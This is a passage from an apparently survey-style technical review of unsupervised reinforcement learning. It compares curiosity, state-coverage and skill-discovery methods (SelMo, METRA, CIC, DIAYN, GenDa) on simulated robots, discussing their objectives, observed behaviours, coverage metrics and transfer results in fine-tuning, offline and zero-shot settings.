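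CIC's skills produced movement, but most didn't look like recognisable behaviours. Laskin and colleagues describe most as "more chaotic" and say that structured behaviours appear when one fixes a particular skill vector. They isolated balancing, walking and flipping on Walker and Quadruped this way, as well as arm movement without locked joints on Jaco. They selected these examples from a 64-dimensional skill space and don't report how common such behaviours were.

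A smaller experiment shows more clearly what the skill input does. Laskin and colleagues trained CIC on a point that slides around a flat, walled area, with a single number as the skill, and plotted the direction of motion at each location. The direction changed with the skill. Near the centre, the skills together produced motion in every direction, and near the edges the motion avoided the walls. Many movements were periodic. The point has no joints and can't adopt a pose, so the experiment can't show how CIC avoids poses.

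An agent that moves more isn't necessarily a better starting point for a task. Laskin and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, DIAYN did about as well as CIC on Quadruped's stand and jump tasks (851 against 761, and 660 against 595, with standard errors of 42 to 54), although they call DIAYN's poses "not particularly useful" for later tasks. On Walker, DIAYN did much worse than CIC on all four tasks. Perhaps the results differ because a four-legged body that has learned to hold itself still is already close to standing.

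### Curious agents drop old behaviours as they learn new ones

The most detailed description of a curious agent's behaviour comes from Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*. Their method, SelMo, is knowledge-based. Like ICM, it rewards the agent for the errors of a network $f$ that predicts the next state:

$$r = \tanh\big(\eta\,\lVert f(s,a) - s'\rVert^2\big), \qquad \eta = 10.$$

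The $\tanh$ function keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Groth and colleagues trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each and described what each did over time. One was a Jaco arm with two cubes in a bin with sloping walls, and the other was OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints.

The arm went through these stages:

- It soon began pushing both cubes around, and found that pushing them up the sloping walls made them easier to pick up.
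- After about 15,000 episodes, it came to prefer the red cube and lifted it for sustained periods.
- After about 25,000, it could lift a cube without using the walls.
- After about 40,000, it carried cubes over long distances at a lower height and took them out of the workspace.
- After about 70,000, it balanced cubes on their edges and corners.
- After about 80,000, it started moving both cubes at once.

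The humanoid learned to balance within about 2,000 episodes and then stumbled forwards and backwards with small steps. After about 30,000 episodes, it swung its arms to take bigger steps, and by 40,000 it could stand on one foot with the other leg stretched out. It then learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to discover sitting down. It moved around on the ground for a while, then went back to walking around episode 55,000, now with quick turns and backward leaps. After about 70,000 episodes, it returned to balancing on one leg, with variations such as bending the knee.

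These changes follow from the reward. As the agent repeats a behaviour, the network learns to predict the results, so its errors shrink and the behaviour stops earning reward. The agent then moves on to another behaviour, and training gradually overwrites the earlier one. The policy therefore has one main behaviour at any moment, whereas a skill-learning agent can keep several and switch between them by changing the skill vector. To preserve earlier behaviours, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and used some of the copies to help a new agent learn to lift a cube.

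The timeline suggests a problem for benchmarks that save an agent's weights after a fixed number of steps. A curiosity method's score may depend on which behaviour the agent happens to be practising at that point, and the weights may be saved before the most useful behaviours emerge. URLB's 2 million steps of pretraining would be only 5,000 of the arm's 400-step episodes. On Groth and colleagues' timeline, the first sustained lifting came after about 6 million steps. This is only a rough comparison because the learning algorithms and environments differ.

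The cubes probably account for much of the variety in the arm's behaviour. Of the 72 numbers in the state, 48 describe the two cubes, so the arm could cause large prediction errors by moving them. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting a cube brought a high reward because it added a new dimension to predict, the cube's height. URLB's Jaco tasks only require the arm to reach a position. This difference may partly explain why curiosity produced more interesting behaviour here, though nobody has tested that by removing the cubes.

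The humanoid's environment also favoured staying upright, as Gym's does for Hopper. An episode ended early if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, and Groth and colleagues attribute the early balancing to this rule. The later behaviours are harder to explain this way, because an agent could have stayed upright without learning to turn or leap.

Each timeline shows a single seed. Groth and colleagues say that varied behaviour emerges consistently, but they don't report how often each behaviour appeared in other runs. They measured the arm's reaching and lifting and the humanoid's walking by running each saved policy 20 times, and identified the other behaviours by watching. They point out that rewards written in advance can capture only a fraction of what an agent discovers. Measuring only walking, for example, would have missed the sitting and the one-legged balancing.

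### METRA rewards distance in time

Watching an agent can reveal behaviours that nobody thought to measure, but it doesn't scale to many methods and seeds. Measuring state coverage does scale, and researchers have used it most with distance-maximising methods. LSD, which rewards an agent for moving far in its skill's direction, uses the Euclidean distance between states. Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) rescales this distance to give more weight to changes that are hard for the agent to make.

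Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replace both with temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. METRA stands for Metric-Aware Abstraction. Its starting point is mutual information, which one can write as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions:

$$I(S;Z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s,z)\,\Vert\,p(s)\,p(z)\big).$$

The first distribution describes the states and skills that really occur together. The second describes what we would see if the state had nothing to do with the skill. The divergence between them depends on how easily one can tell them apart, and takes no account of distance. METRA uses the Wasserstein distance instead:

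$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)\,p(z)\big).$$

If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand we move and how far. If skills already lead to places that don't overlap, moving those places further apart increases the Wasserstein distance but leaves mutual information the same.

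Computing this directly would be difficult, so Park and colleagues use a standard result that turns it into a search for a scoring function:

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \sup_{f}\;\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{together}}\big[f(s,z)\big] - \mathbb E_{\text{random}}\big[f(s,z)\big]\Big).$$

The first expectation is the average score of states and skills that occur together, and the second is the average score of random pairs. The function $f$ must obey a Lipschitz constraint, as $\phi$ does in LSD.

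Three simplifications then lead to a usable reward. Park and colleagues write the score as $\phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi$ is a network that turns a state into a vector. They consider only the last state of an episode. They also choose skills that average to zero, which makes the second expectation vanish. The vector for the last state equals the vector for the first state plus all the changes along the way, and the starting state doesn't depend on the skill, so the objective becomes

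$$\sup_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s')\rVert \le 1$$

for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$ that are one step apart. The agent's reward at each step is the term inside the sum, which is the same as LSD's. Only the constraint on $\phi$ is different.

Limiting how much $\phi$ can change in one step also limits how much it can change over any number of steps. If the shortest path between two states is 10 steps, their vectors can differ by at most 10, because each step adds at most 1.

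Under METRA's objective, holding a pose is no longer among the best solutions. In a 200-step episode with a skill vector of length 1, an agent that can reach a pose in 10 steps and then holds it earns at most 10. An agent that walks away from the start for all 200 steps could earn up to 200, if no shortcut leads to where it ends up. Waving a leg back and forth doesn't help, because the movements cancel out in the sum.

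$\phi$ outputs vectors with few dimensions, so it can't represent everything about the state. The reward is largest when $\phi$ represents whatever takes longest to change. For a body on a large floor, that is usually its position. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. In their illustration, a two-dimensional $\phi$ leads an agent to run in all directions without trying every possible leg position.

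During training, the constraint becomes a penalty. Park and colleagues update $\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z + \lambda\,\min\big(\varepsilon,\; 1 - \lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert^2\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ rises when $\phi$ takes steps that are too long and falls when it has room to spare, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Soft actor-critic trains the policy.

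### Coverage from coordinates and from images

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five environments that involve moving around or manipulating objects, some with coordinates as input and some with images. They report that it outperformed earlier unsupervised methods and was the first to discover varied ways of moving around from images in Quadruped and Humanoid. They also say that no earlier skill-learning method, presumably including DIAYN and CIC, had learned to move around from images.

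The result on Ant is more surprising, because the agents received coordinates. Park and colleagues found that methods which reward prediction error, uncertainty or state entropy failed to cover Ant's 29-dimensional state space. They suggest that such an agent can get stuck finding new combinations of joint angles without ever exploring its surroundings. This makes sense because only two of the 29 dimensions give Ant's position on the floor. An agent that seeks new states can vary the other 27 instead, and most of them are easier to change.

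This reverses the order of the families in URLB. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exploration methods lead the benchmarks, but doubt that they would still lead in environments with many more states to cover. The two kinds of test also measure different abilities. None of URLB's Walker or Quadruped tasks requires an agent to reach a particular place, so an agent that has tried many leg positions while staying in one place may be well prepared for them, even though those positions don't count towards floor coverage.

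In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) reran METRA and LSD as baselines for a new method, with three seeds per task. Ant learned to travel in every direction when trained by METRA with coordinates as input, and Quadruped did the same with images. LSD failed to produce movement from images in either Cheetah or Quadruped. This supports the LSD paper's warning that Euclidean distance may not work between images. It also suggests that METRA's advantage comes largely from its choice of distance, because the two methods use the same reward.

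### Does METRA still maximise mutual information?

Park and colleagues attribute METRA's success to its move away from mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues instead that METRA fits within mutual-information skill learning, and proposes a simpler method based on this view.

A short calculation shows why the two are close. Write $\Delta$ for the change $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ over one step. For steps long enough to bring METRA's penalty into play, the quantity that $\phi$ maximises is

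$$\Delta^\top z - \lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \lambda \;=\; -\lambda\,\Big\lVert \Delta - \frac{z}{2\lambda}\Big\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{4\lambda} + \lambda.$$

Only the first term on the right-hand side depends on $\phi$. It is largest when $\Delta$ is as close as possible to the skill, up to a scale factor. So METRA trains $\phi$ to predict the skill from a single transition, as a discriminator does in a mutual-information method with continuous skills. The penalty reintroduces the squared length that LSD had removed from the objective.

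The policy's rewards still differ. With a standard discriminator, the agent's reward would peak when $\Delta$ matches the scaled skill exactly and fall if the agent went further. METRA's reward is $\Delta^\top z$, which keeps growing as the agent moves further in the skill's direction and is limited only by the constraint on $\phi$.

METRA therefore seems to learn its representation much as a mutual-information method would, but to train its policy to maximise something else. We can't determine from the coverage results which description is better, because both describe the same algorithm. The disagreement matters more for what to try next. It makes sense to look for better distances if distance is what matters most, but if a well-designed estimate of mutual information works as well, researchers could drop the constraint and keep the older theory.

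METRA belongs with the competence-based methods because its reward depends on the skill. Its coverage is good evidence that skill learning can produce large movements, even when the agent learns from images. It is much weaker evidence that DIAYN's reward can do the same, since that reward has no term for distance.

### What coverage leaves out

A coverage score measures where the agent went but not how it moved. Yang and colleagues found that METRA's HalfCheetah rolled over about 50% of the time. On the similar Cheetah body, the agent learned from images and flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Rolling can carry a body across the floor just as running does, so neither METRA's objective nor the coverage score penalises it.

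Temporal distance may even make this problem harder to notice. A robot can fall in a few steps but may need many more to get up. Because $\phi$ can change only by a limited amount at each step, the standing and fallen states stay close together in $\phi$, however long it takes to get up. METRA's objective therefore gives little weight to a fall.

Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score, which is 1 if the agent has just reached a desirable state and 0 if the state is undesirable. When states are given as coordinates, a language model writes the scoring function. For HalfCheetah, it wrote a rule that checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When states are given as images, a network that compares pictures with text measures whether the scene is closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

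On Cheetah from images, FoG had the lowest rate of flips among the methods tested and covered about as many states as METRA. The FoG agent ran while the METRA agent mostly tumbled, but a coverage chart would show almost no difference between them. In another test, Yang and colleagues instructed FoG that Ant shouldn't go south, and it learned to go only north. This would count as a failure if the agent were scored on all the floor it entered.

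In *COLLIE*, Luan and colleagues argue more generally that exploring uniformly often produces useless or harmful skills, especially in large environments where many states are irrelevant or dangerous. If they are right, higher coverage could mean that an agent has spent more of its training on useless or harmful behaviour.

Coverage can also make an agent's repertoire look larger than it is. In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that a flat floor looks the same from every direction, so walking north and walking east are the same behaviour in different orientations. Methods that ignore this symmetry have to learn each direction separately. Chang and colleagues prove that when the environment has this symmetry, one of the best solutions for a distance-maximising agent has it too, meaning that rotating the state and the skill together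 rotates the agent's action in the same way.

Building this symmetry into the agent reportedly gives broader coverage than a strong distance-based baseline. This helps efficiency, but it also shows how floor coverage differs from variety of behaviour. An agent with only one gait could cover the whole floor if it steers well, while an agent that can jump, sit and balance on one leg might never leave its starting square.

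Coverage is measured across all skills combined. CIC's agent covered the whole two-dimensional maze, but its skills overlapped so much that choosing one gave little control over where the agent went. Two methods with the same coverage could therefore differ greatly in how much control their skills give.

### Scoring recorded behaviour

A third approach avoids training agents on the objectives being compared. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) takes recordings of agents that have already trained and calculates how well each one would have scored on three intrinsic objectives. The recordings come from three Atari games and Minecraft. The objectives correspond roughly to the three families:

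- **Input entropy** measures how varied the agent's observations were, so it is closest to the data-based objectives.
- **Information gain** measures how much the agent's experience would teach a model of the environment, so it is closest to the knowledge-based ones.
- **Empowerment** measures how strongly the agent's actions influence what it later observes. It is the nearest of the three to competence-based objectives, though it doesn't involve skills.

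The paper then calculates how closely each objective tracks task reward, and how closely it tracks the similarity between the agent's behaviour and that of human players. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. With all environments combined, the correlations are:

| Objective | Closest family | With task reward | With similarity to humans |
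|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | Data | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | Knowledge | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | Competence | 0.41 | 0.66 |

All three objectives correlate more strongly with human behaviour than with task reward. Empowerment has the lowest correlation in both columns, which fits the poor average results of skill learning in URLB. But the differences in the task-reward column are small, and no objective predicted task reward reliably in every environment. Across environments, the correlation with task reward ranged from 0.19 to 0.98 for input entropy, from 0.03 to 0.91 for information gain, and from 0.00 to 0.61 for empowerment.

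Input entropy correlated with human similarity much more consistently (0.83 to 0.96) than empowerment did (0.44 to 0.93). Part of input entropy's correlation could be automatic, since an agent that sees more of a game has more chances to see what human players see.

Input entropy and information gain had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00 in every environment, so a data-based score and a knowledge-based score would rank the agents almost identically on these recordings. Empowerment correlated less with both, so it seems to measure something different. The distinction between competence-based objectives and the other two families may therefore matter more than the one between data-based and knowledge-based objectives.

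Scoring recorded behaviour on an objective is very different from training an agent on it. During training, an agent looks for the easiest way to raise its reward, including ways that no recorded agent had tried. A recording of someone playing well might score highly on DIAYN's objective, yet an agent trained on that objective may find that a few poses score just as highly. Likewise, input entropy may track sensible behaviour until an agent finds a source of noise. Scores on recordings can't reveal these shortcuts, so they are most useful for ruling out objectives that rank good behaviour poorly.

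The high correlations for input entropy in the games may not carry over to Walker or Ant. In a game, most possible observations come from the world around the player, and seeing more of them usually requires making progress, whereas a simulated robot can keep producing new observations just by moving its joints.

### Observed behaviours by family

Researchers measured the behaviours in the table below, except those marked with an asterisk, which they only saw in videos or images.

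| Family | Method | Body and input | Behaviour before any task reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | SelMo | Jaco arm with cubes, coordinates | Reaching for and lifting cubes | Scores on hand-written rewards, one seed |
| Knowledge | SelMo | Jaco arm with cubes, coordinates | Balancing cubes on edges, moving both at once* | Videos only, one seed |
| Knowledge | SelMo | OP3 humanoid, coordinates | Walking forwards and backwards | Scores on hand-written rewards, one seed |
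| Knowledge | SelMo | OP3 humanoid, coordinates | Sitting, leaping, standing on one leg* | Videos only, one seed |
| Knowledge and data | Several exploration methods | Ant, coordinates | Failing to cover the state space | State coverage |
| Competence | DIAYN | Walker and Quadruped, coordinates | Frozen poses* | Images and videos only |
| Competence | DIAYN | Half-cheetah and Hopper in Gym, coordinates | Running forwards and backwards | Task reward |
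| Competence | CIC | Walker and Quadruped, coordinates | Mostly chaotic movement, with some walking, flipping and balancing* | Images and videos only |
| Competence | CIC | Jaco arm, coordinates | Moving without locking its joints* | Images and videos only |
| Competence | LSD | Ant, coordinates | Travelling far in almost every direction | Floor coverage |
| Competence | LSD | Cheetah and Quadruped, images | Hardly moving | State coverage and plotted paths |
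| Competence | METRA | Ant, coordinates | Travelling in every direction | Plotted paths |
| Competence | METRA | HalfCheetah, coordinates; Cheetah, images | Travelling, often by rolling or flipping | Rate of rolls and flips |
| Competence | METRA | Quadruped, images | Travelling in every direction | State coverage and plotted paths |

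## Whether what is learned transfers to new tasks

An agent that runs in every direction before it gets any task reward may still be badly prepared for a particular task. It depends partly on what the agent is allowed to keep. It could keep the weights of its networks, one of its skills, the data it collected, or a representation, which is a learned way of encoding states. The usual tests each keep some of these and discard the rest:

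| What the agent keeps | Test | What still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Fine-tuning, as in URLB | The whole policy, for 100,000 steps |
| Its skills | A frozen skill policy with a new controller on top | Only the controller, which picks the skills |
| Collected data | Adding task rewards to the data and training offline | A new policy, with no further interaction |
| A representation | Zero-shot evaluation | Nothing, apart from fitting the reward |

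URLB empties the replay buffer before fine-tuning, so an agent that explored extremely well but ended up with useless weights would do badly on it. The same agent would do very well on a test of the data it collected.

### Why a set of skills can't cover every task

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that maximising mutual information doesn't generally produce a set of skills that includes the best policy for every task, however many skills the agent can learn.

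They describe each policy by its state distribution $\rho(s)$, the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a task reward that depends only on the state, the policy's average reward is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s).$$

If an agent can achieve two state distributions, it can also achieve any mixture of them. The achievable distributions therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Average reward is linear in the state distribution $\rho$, so for any reward some corner is among the best distributions, and every corner is best for some reward. To have an optimal skill for every task, the agent would need a skill at each corner.

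Suppose a robot moves between a left room, a right room and a corridor. It has to spend at least 20% of its time in the corridor and can spend at most 40% there, and it can divide the rest between the rooms however it likes. The polytope has four corners, written here as shares of time in the left room, right room and corridor:

- (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), which use the corridor as little as possible
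- (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), which use it as much as possible

Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average over all skills:

$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\Vert\,\rho(s)\big)\Big].$$

If the robot has one skill for each room and avoids the corridor, the average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Each skill's divergence from it is $0.8\log 2$, or about 0.55. The two corridor-heavy policies each have a divergence of only about 0.52, so giving either of them any probability would lower the mutual information, and the robot ends up with two skills. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each step in the corridor, both skills average a reward of 0.2 per step, half of what the best policy gets.

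The same thing happens in general. When mutual information is maximized, all skills are equally far from their average, and no achievable policy is farther from it. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, unless the corners line up in a special way, at most as many distinct skills as there are states can meet this condition, and any extra skills are duplicates. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is up to 1,024 corners but at most 10 distinct skills. Including actions in the mutual information doesn't solve this. In one of their examples, the skills covered three of six corners whether or not actions were included.

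The result is partly favorable to the skills, because all of them sit at corners and each is therefore optimal for some reward. But that reward may not be one anyone cares about. For example, lying on the floor with one knee bent is optimal for a robot if the task rewards exactly that pose.

Maximizing mutual information favors unusual policies, so it can miss a useful policy that resembles the average. This is more relevant to URLB than the limit on the number of skills, which probably doesn't hold agents back there because the bodies they control have continuous and effectively endless states.

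Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extend this analysis in *Task Adaptation from Skills*. They argue that adapting to a task also depends on how well each skill is separated from the others, which high mutual information doesn't guarantee. They replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which METRA also uses, and propose an algorithm that can in theory find every corner. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that could do this.

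### The average of the skills as a starting point

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result, which concerns the average of the skills. Suppose an agent starts with state distribution $\rho$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new distribution $\rho^*$. Its cost is

$$\min_{\rho^*}\;\Big(\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]\Big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\Vert\,\rho).$$

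The part in large brackets is the regret, or how much less the agent earns than the best policy $\rho^+$. The last term charges the agent for changing its behaviour. The best starting point is the one with the lowest cost on the worst possible task, and we can find it in three steps:

1. The agent can always move all the way to $\rho^+$. It then has no regret and pays only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\Vert\rho)$, so its cost is never higher than that.
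2. An adversary can choose the reward $r(s) = \log\rho^+(s) - \log\rho(s)$, for which no smaller move is cheaper. The worst-case cost is therefore the divergence from the starting point to the furthest achievable policy.
3. The best start makes this largest divergence as small as possible. By a known result in information theory, the average state distribution of skills that maximise mutual information does exactly this.

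For the robot, the best starting point is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), from which the divergence to the policy for any task is at most about 0.55. Starting from the left-room skill alone would be much worse, because that skill never enters the right room and so its divergence to a policy that stays there is infinite.

URLB's fine-tuning procedure picks one skill and keeps it, so this guarantee doesn't apply. To use the average, an agent could draw a new skill at random for each episode, or train a single policy with the same state distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues show that such a policy always exists.

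The result also assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another, without collecting data or working out which weights to change. This is unrealistically powerful, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it is idealised. A real agent may find it very hard to learn a new gait, even one that would barely change its state distribution. And since the guarantee is for the worst-case reward, a different starting point could easily be better for ordinary tasks like standing and walking.

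### Choosing a skill before fine-tuning

URLB allows 100,000 steps for fine-tuning, and 4,000 of those are for choosing a skill, which leaves little time to try each one. Laskin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing CIC's skill and found that a grid search worked best with so few steps. In their example, the grid runs from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, so each of the 11 candidates gets about 360 steps, or roughly a third of an episode. A skill that takes a while to get the body upright could easily look worthless in that time.

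The differences between CIC's skills appeared in tests on Quadruped's stand and run tasks before fine-tuning, so further training might have removed them.

Such differences can persist through fine-tuning, though. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BeCL separately from each of its 16 skills on the same two tasks, several skills still did poorly at the end, including three on the stand task. The skills share one set of weights and differ only in the skill vector, so good weights evidently don't guarantee good transfer if the agent starts with the wrong skill.

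Yang and colleagues tested BeCL with between 4 and 64 skills. Using more skills improved its scores on Walker's harder tasks, run and flip, but 4 were enough for the stand task.

Searching for a skill probably doesn't slow learning much, because the agent stores the experience it collects while choosing and learns from it later. In the BeCL experiments, the networks didn't update during the first 4,000 steps anyway, although BeCL picked its skill at random instead of searching for one. Picking a bad skill is likely to be a bigger problem than the search.

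### Keeping the data instead of the weights

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested what agents can learn from exploration data alone. Their procedure, ExORL, has three stages:

1. **Collect.** An agent acts for 1 million steps without a task reward, using one of URLB's eight intrinsic rewards or purely random actions.
2. **Relabel.** The researchers calculate the task reward for every stored transition. They can do this for any number of tasks with the same data.
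3. **Learn.** A new policy trains on the relabelled data for 500,000 updates, without acting in the environment. The researchers then measure its return.

Learning from fixed data is usually difficult because the critic may overestimate the value of actions that the data don't contain, and the policy can't try those actions to correct the error. Algorithms designed for offline learning therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Yarats and colleagues compared three of these with TD3, which has no such constraint, and TD3 usually did best. They suggest that exploration data are varied enough to make the constraint unnecessary, and that an unconstrained learner can more easily combine parts of different trajectories.

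Exploration data also transferred better than data from an agent trained on one task. On Walker, data that ProtoRL collected without a reward led to 106% higher performance, averaged over four tasks, than data from an agent trained to stand. The standing agent's data was of little use for tasks other than standing.

For their main comparison, Yarats and colleagues chose ICM, ProtoRL and APS, one method from each family. On Walker, all three did much better than random actions and produced similar results, so the choice of family hardly seems to have mattered there. The data they collected were enough to nearly solve standing and walking, while running was further from solved.

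On the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight intrinsic rewards. Yarats and colleagues explain that the exploring agents moved the arm outside the workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand close to its starting position. In the later world-model experiments, random actions were also among the best ways to pretrain on Jaco. An arm that has to reach nearby targets may not need much exploration.

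### The ranking by data and the ranking by weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a fuller ranking from a later experiment with the same design, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation*. They collected data with seven of URLB's methods and trained offline on eight tasks. The table shows their results beside the fine-tuning scores from Yang and colleagues' BeCL experiments. Each value is the average return over a body's four tasks. The two experiments trained their agents differently, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

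| Method | Family | Walker, data | Walker, weights | Quadruped, data | Quadruped, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Knowledge | 291 | 547 | 121 | 186 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 622 | 485 | 757 | 458 |
| RND | Knowledge | 568 | 648 | 768 | 605 |
| APT | Data | 623 | 674 | 696 | 471 |
| SMM | Competence | 269 | 643 | 184 | 182 |
| DIAYN | Competence | 335 | 446 | 220 | 517 |
| APS | Competence | 399 | 468 | 183 | 353 |

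State coverage ranks first, curiosity second and skill learning last in all four columns. But APT is the only state-coverage method here, and ICM lowers the curiosity average. In the original URLB runs, skill learning was also slightly ahead of state coverage on Quadruped, so whether the order is the same in all four columns depends on which fine-tuning results we use.

Skill-learning methods fall much further behind when only their data, not their weights, are transferred to new tasks. On Quadruped, the three skill-learning methods averaged 74% of APT's return when their weights were transferred and 28% when only their data were.

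The ranking of individual methods changes a lot between fine-tuning the pretrained weights and training a new policy on the collected data. DIAYN had the second-best weights on Quadruped, but a new policy trained on its data did badly. On the stand task, DIAYN scored 718 after fine-tuning, while the new policy scored 331. This would fit an agent that holds poses, which may prepare it for standing but leaves little else in the data. Fine-tuning lets the agent collect the experience it lacks, which an offline learner can't do.

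Disagreement shows the opposite pattern. It collected the best data of the seven methods on six of the eight tasks, including three Walker tasks. But when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned its weights on Walker, it averaged 485, well below the 628 of an agent without pretraining. A curious agent moves on from behaviours once they become predictable, so its final policy may poorly represent the behaviours it has tried, while its data include all of them.

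The two data experiments produced different results for ICM. Using its data, Zhang and colleagues got returns of 466 on Walker stand and 411 on walk, out of a maximum of 1,000, whereas Yarats and colleagues nearly solved both tasks. The amount of data, the offline learner or the implementation could explain the difference. ICM's low scores in the table therefore seem to be weak evidence about prediction error.

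There is also a theoretical reason to keep data. A large enough dataset can support a near-optimal policy for every task, whereas a limited set of skills will leave out the best policy for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their method, GFA-RFE. With high probability, after $K$ episodes of exploration, the policy it computes for any reward falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many episodes.

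The proof for GFA-RFE assumes that the agent can estimate its uncertainty to within a constant factor. The practical version uses the variance between several critics as this estimate. In the experiments, GFA-RFE did about as well as APT, Disagreement and RND, and came first on one of the eight tasks. The guarantee covers efficient exploration when the agent can measure its own uncertainty, so it supports knowledge-based methods more than skill learning.

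### Solving a task without further training

Offline training still requires training a new policy for each task. Zero-shot methods try to avoid this by preparing policies for a range of rewards in advance. One approach uses successor features, again treating the task reward as a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top w$. During pretraining, the agent learns a policy $\pi_z$ for every weight vector $z$ to maximise $\varphi(s)^\top z$. When given a task, the agent estimates $w$ by linear regression on some states labelled with their rewards, then follows $\pi_w$.

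This works only if the features can express the reward. If $\varphi$ contains the agent's horizontal coordinates, a reward for being far north is a weighted sum of them, but a reward for standing close to a particular point isn't.

Forward-backward representations learn the features and the predictions together. One network, $F$, describes where policy $\pi_z$ will go after an action, and another, $B$, describes the places it could reach. They are trained so that $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimates how often the agent will later visit $s'$, relative to how often $s'$ appears in the data. To turn a reward into a skill vector, the agent averages over the data:

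$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r.$$

The second formula follows because the expected return is the sum of future visits times the reward at each place. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q$.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier tested both approaches on URLB tasks in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022). They trained every method on existing datasets, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the comparison. Forward-backward representations did best, reaching about 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning when the dataset was good. How well successor features performed depended heavily on the choice of features, and those based on APS's diversity objective gave inconsistent results.

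Like skill-learning agents, these agents use a vector to select behaviour. But their vector has a known relation to a reward, so they don't need to search for a skill by trial and error. The agents still need good data, which came from agents with other objectives. This suggests using a curiosity or coverage method to explore and a separate method to learn the policies.

### Skills that depend on where the agent starts

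So far, each agent has attempted its new task under the same conditions as in pretraining. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) pretrained an agent with METRA, always starting it at the centre of a large floor. When they moved the starting position but kept the same skill vector, the agent took a quite different path.

The likely cause is that METRA's policy receives the agent's absolute position. The policy has learned to "go north" from the places the agent usually passes through with that skill, and the same skill may produce a different movement elsewhere.

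Park and colleagues measured the effect by freezing each skill policy and training a controller to reach random goals by choosing a skill every few steps. They compared METRA, CSF (the simpler mutual-information method from *Can a MISL Fly?*) and their own method, GenDa. The table gives success rates over four seeds, first with a fixed start and then with a random one. In each case, the controller was trained and tested under the same conditions.

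| Body and input | METRA, fixed → random | CSF, fixed → random | GenDa, fixed → random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, coordinates | 0.52 → 0.04 | 0.35 → 0.08 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| Quadruped, coordinates | 0.81 → 0.04 | 0.50 → 0.01 | 0.78 → 0.35 |
| Humanoid, images | 0.35 → 0.16 | 0.36 → 0.18 | 0.48 → 0.30 |
| Quadruped, images | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.40 |

When the start was random, METRA and CSF almost stopped working with coordinates as input. With images, their success rates fell by about half, perhaps because a picture gives the position less directly. The controller trained for only 20,000 steps with coordinates and 40,000 with images, so some of the failures might disappear with more training, although GenDa's controller trained for the same number of steps.

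GenDa removes most of the position information before the policy sees it. METRA's network $\phi$ already captures slowly changing information such as position, so GenDa trains a second encoding $\ell$ to keep whatever $\phi$ leaves out. It does this by maximising

$$I(\ell;s) - I(\ell;\phi(s)).$$

The first term rewards $\ell$ for describing the state, and the second penalises it for repeating what $\phi$ contains. The policy then receives $\ell$ and the skill vector instead of the full state. In the LSD experiments, researchers hid Ant's position from the policy by hand, whereas GenDa learns what to hide.

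GenDa also changes how the agent learns from old data. As $\phi$ changes during training, a stored trajectory may no longer fit the skill that produced it. GenDa relabels the trajectory with the direction it took according to the current $\phi$:

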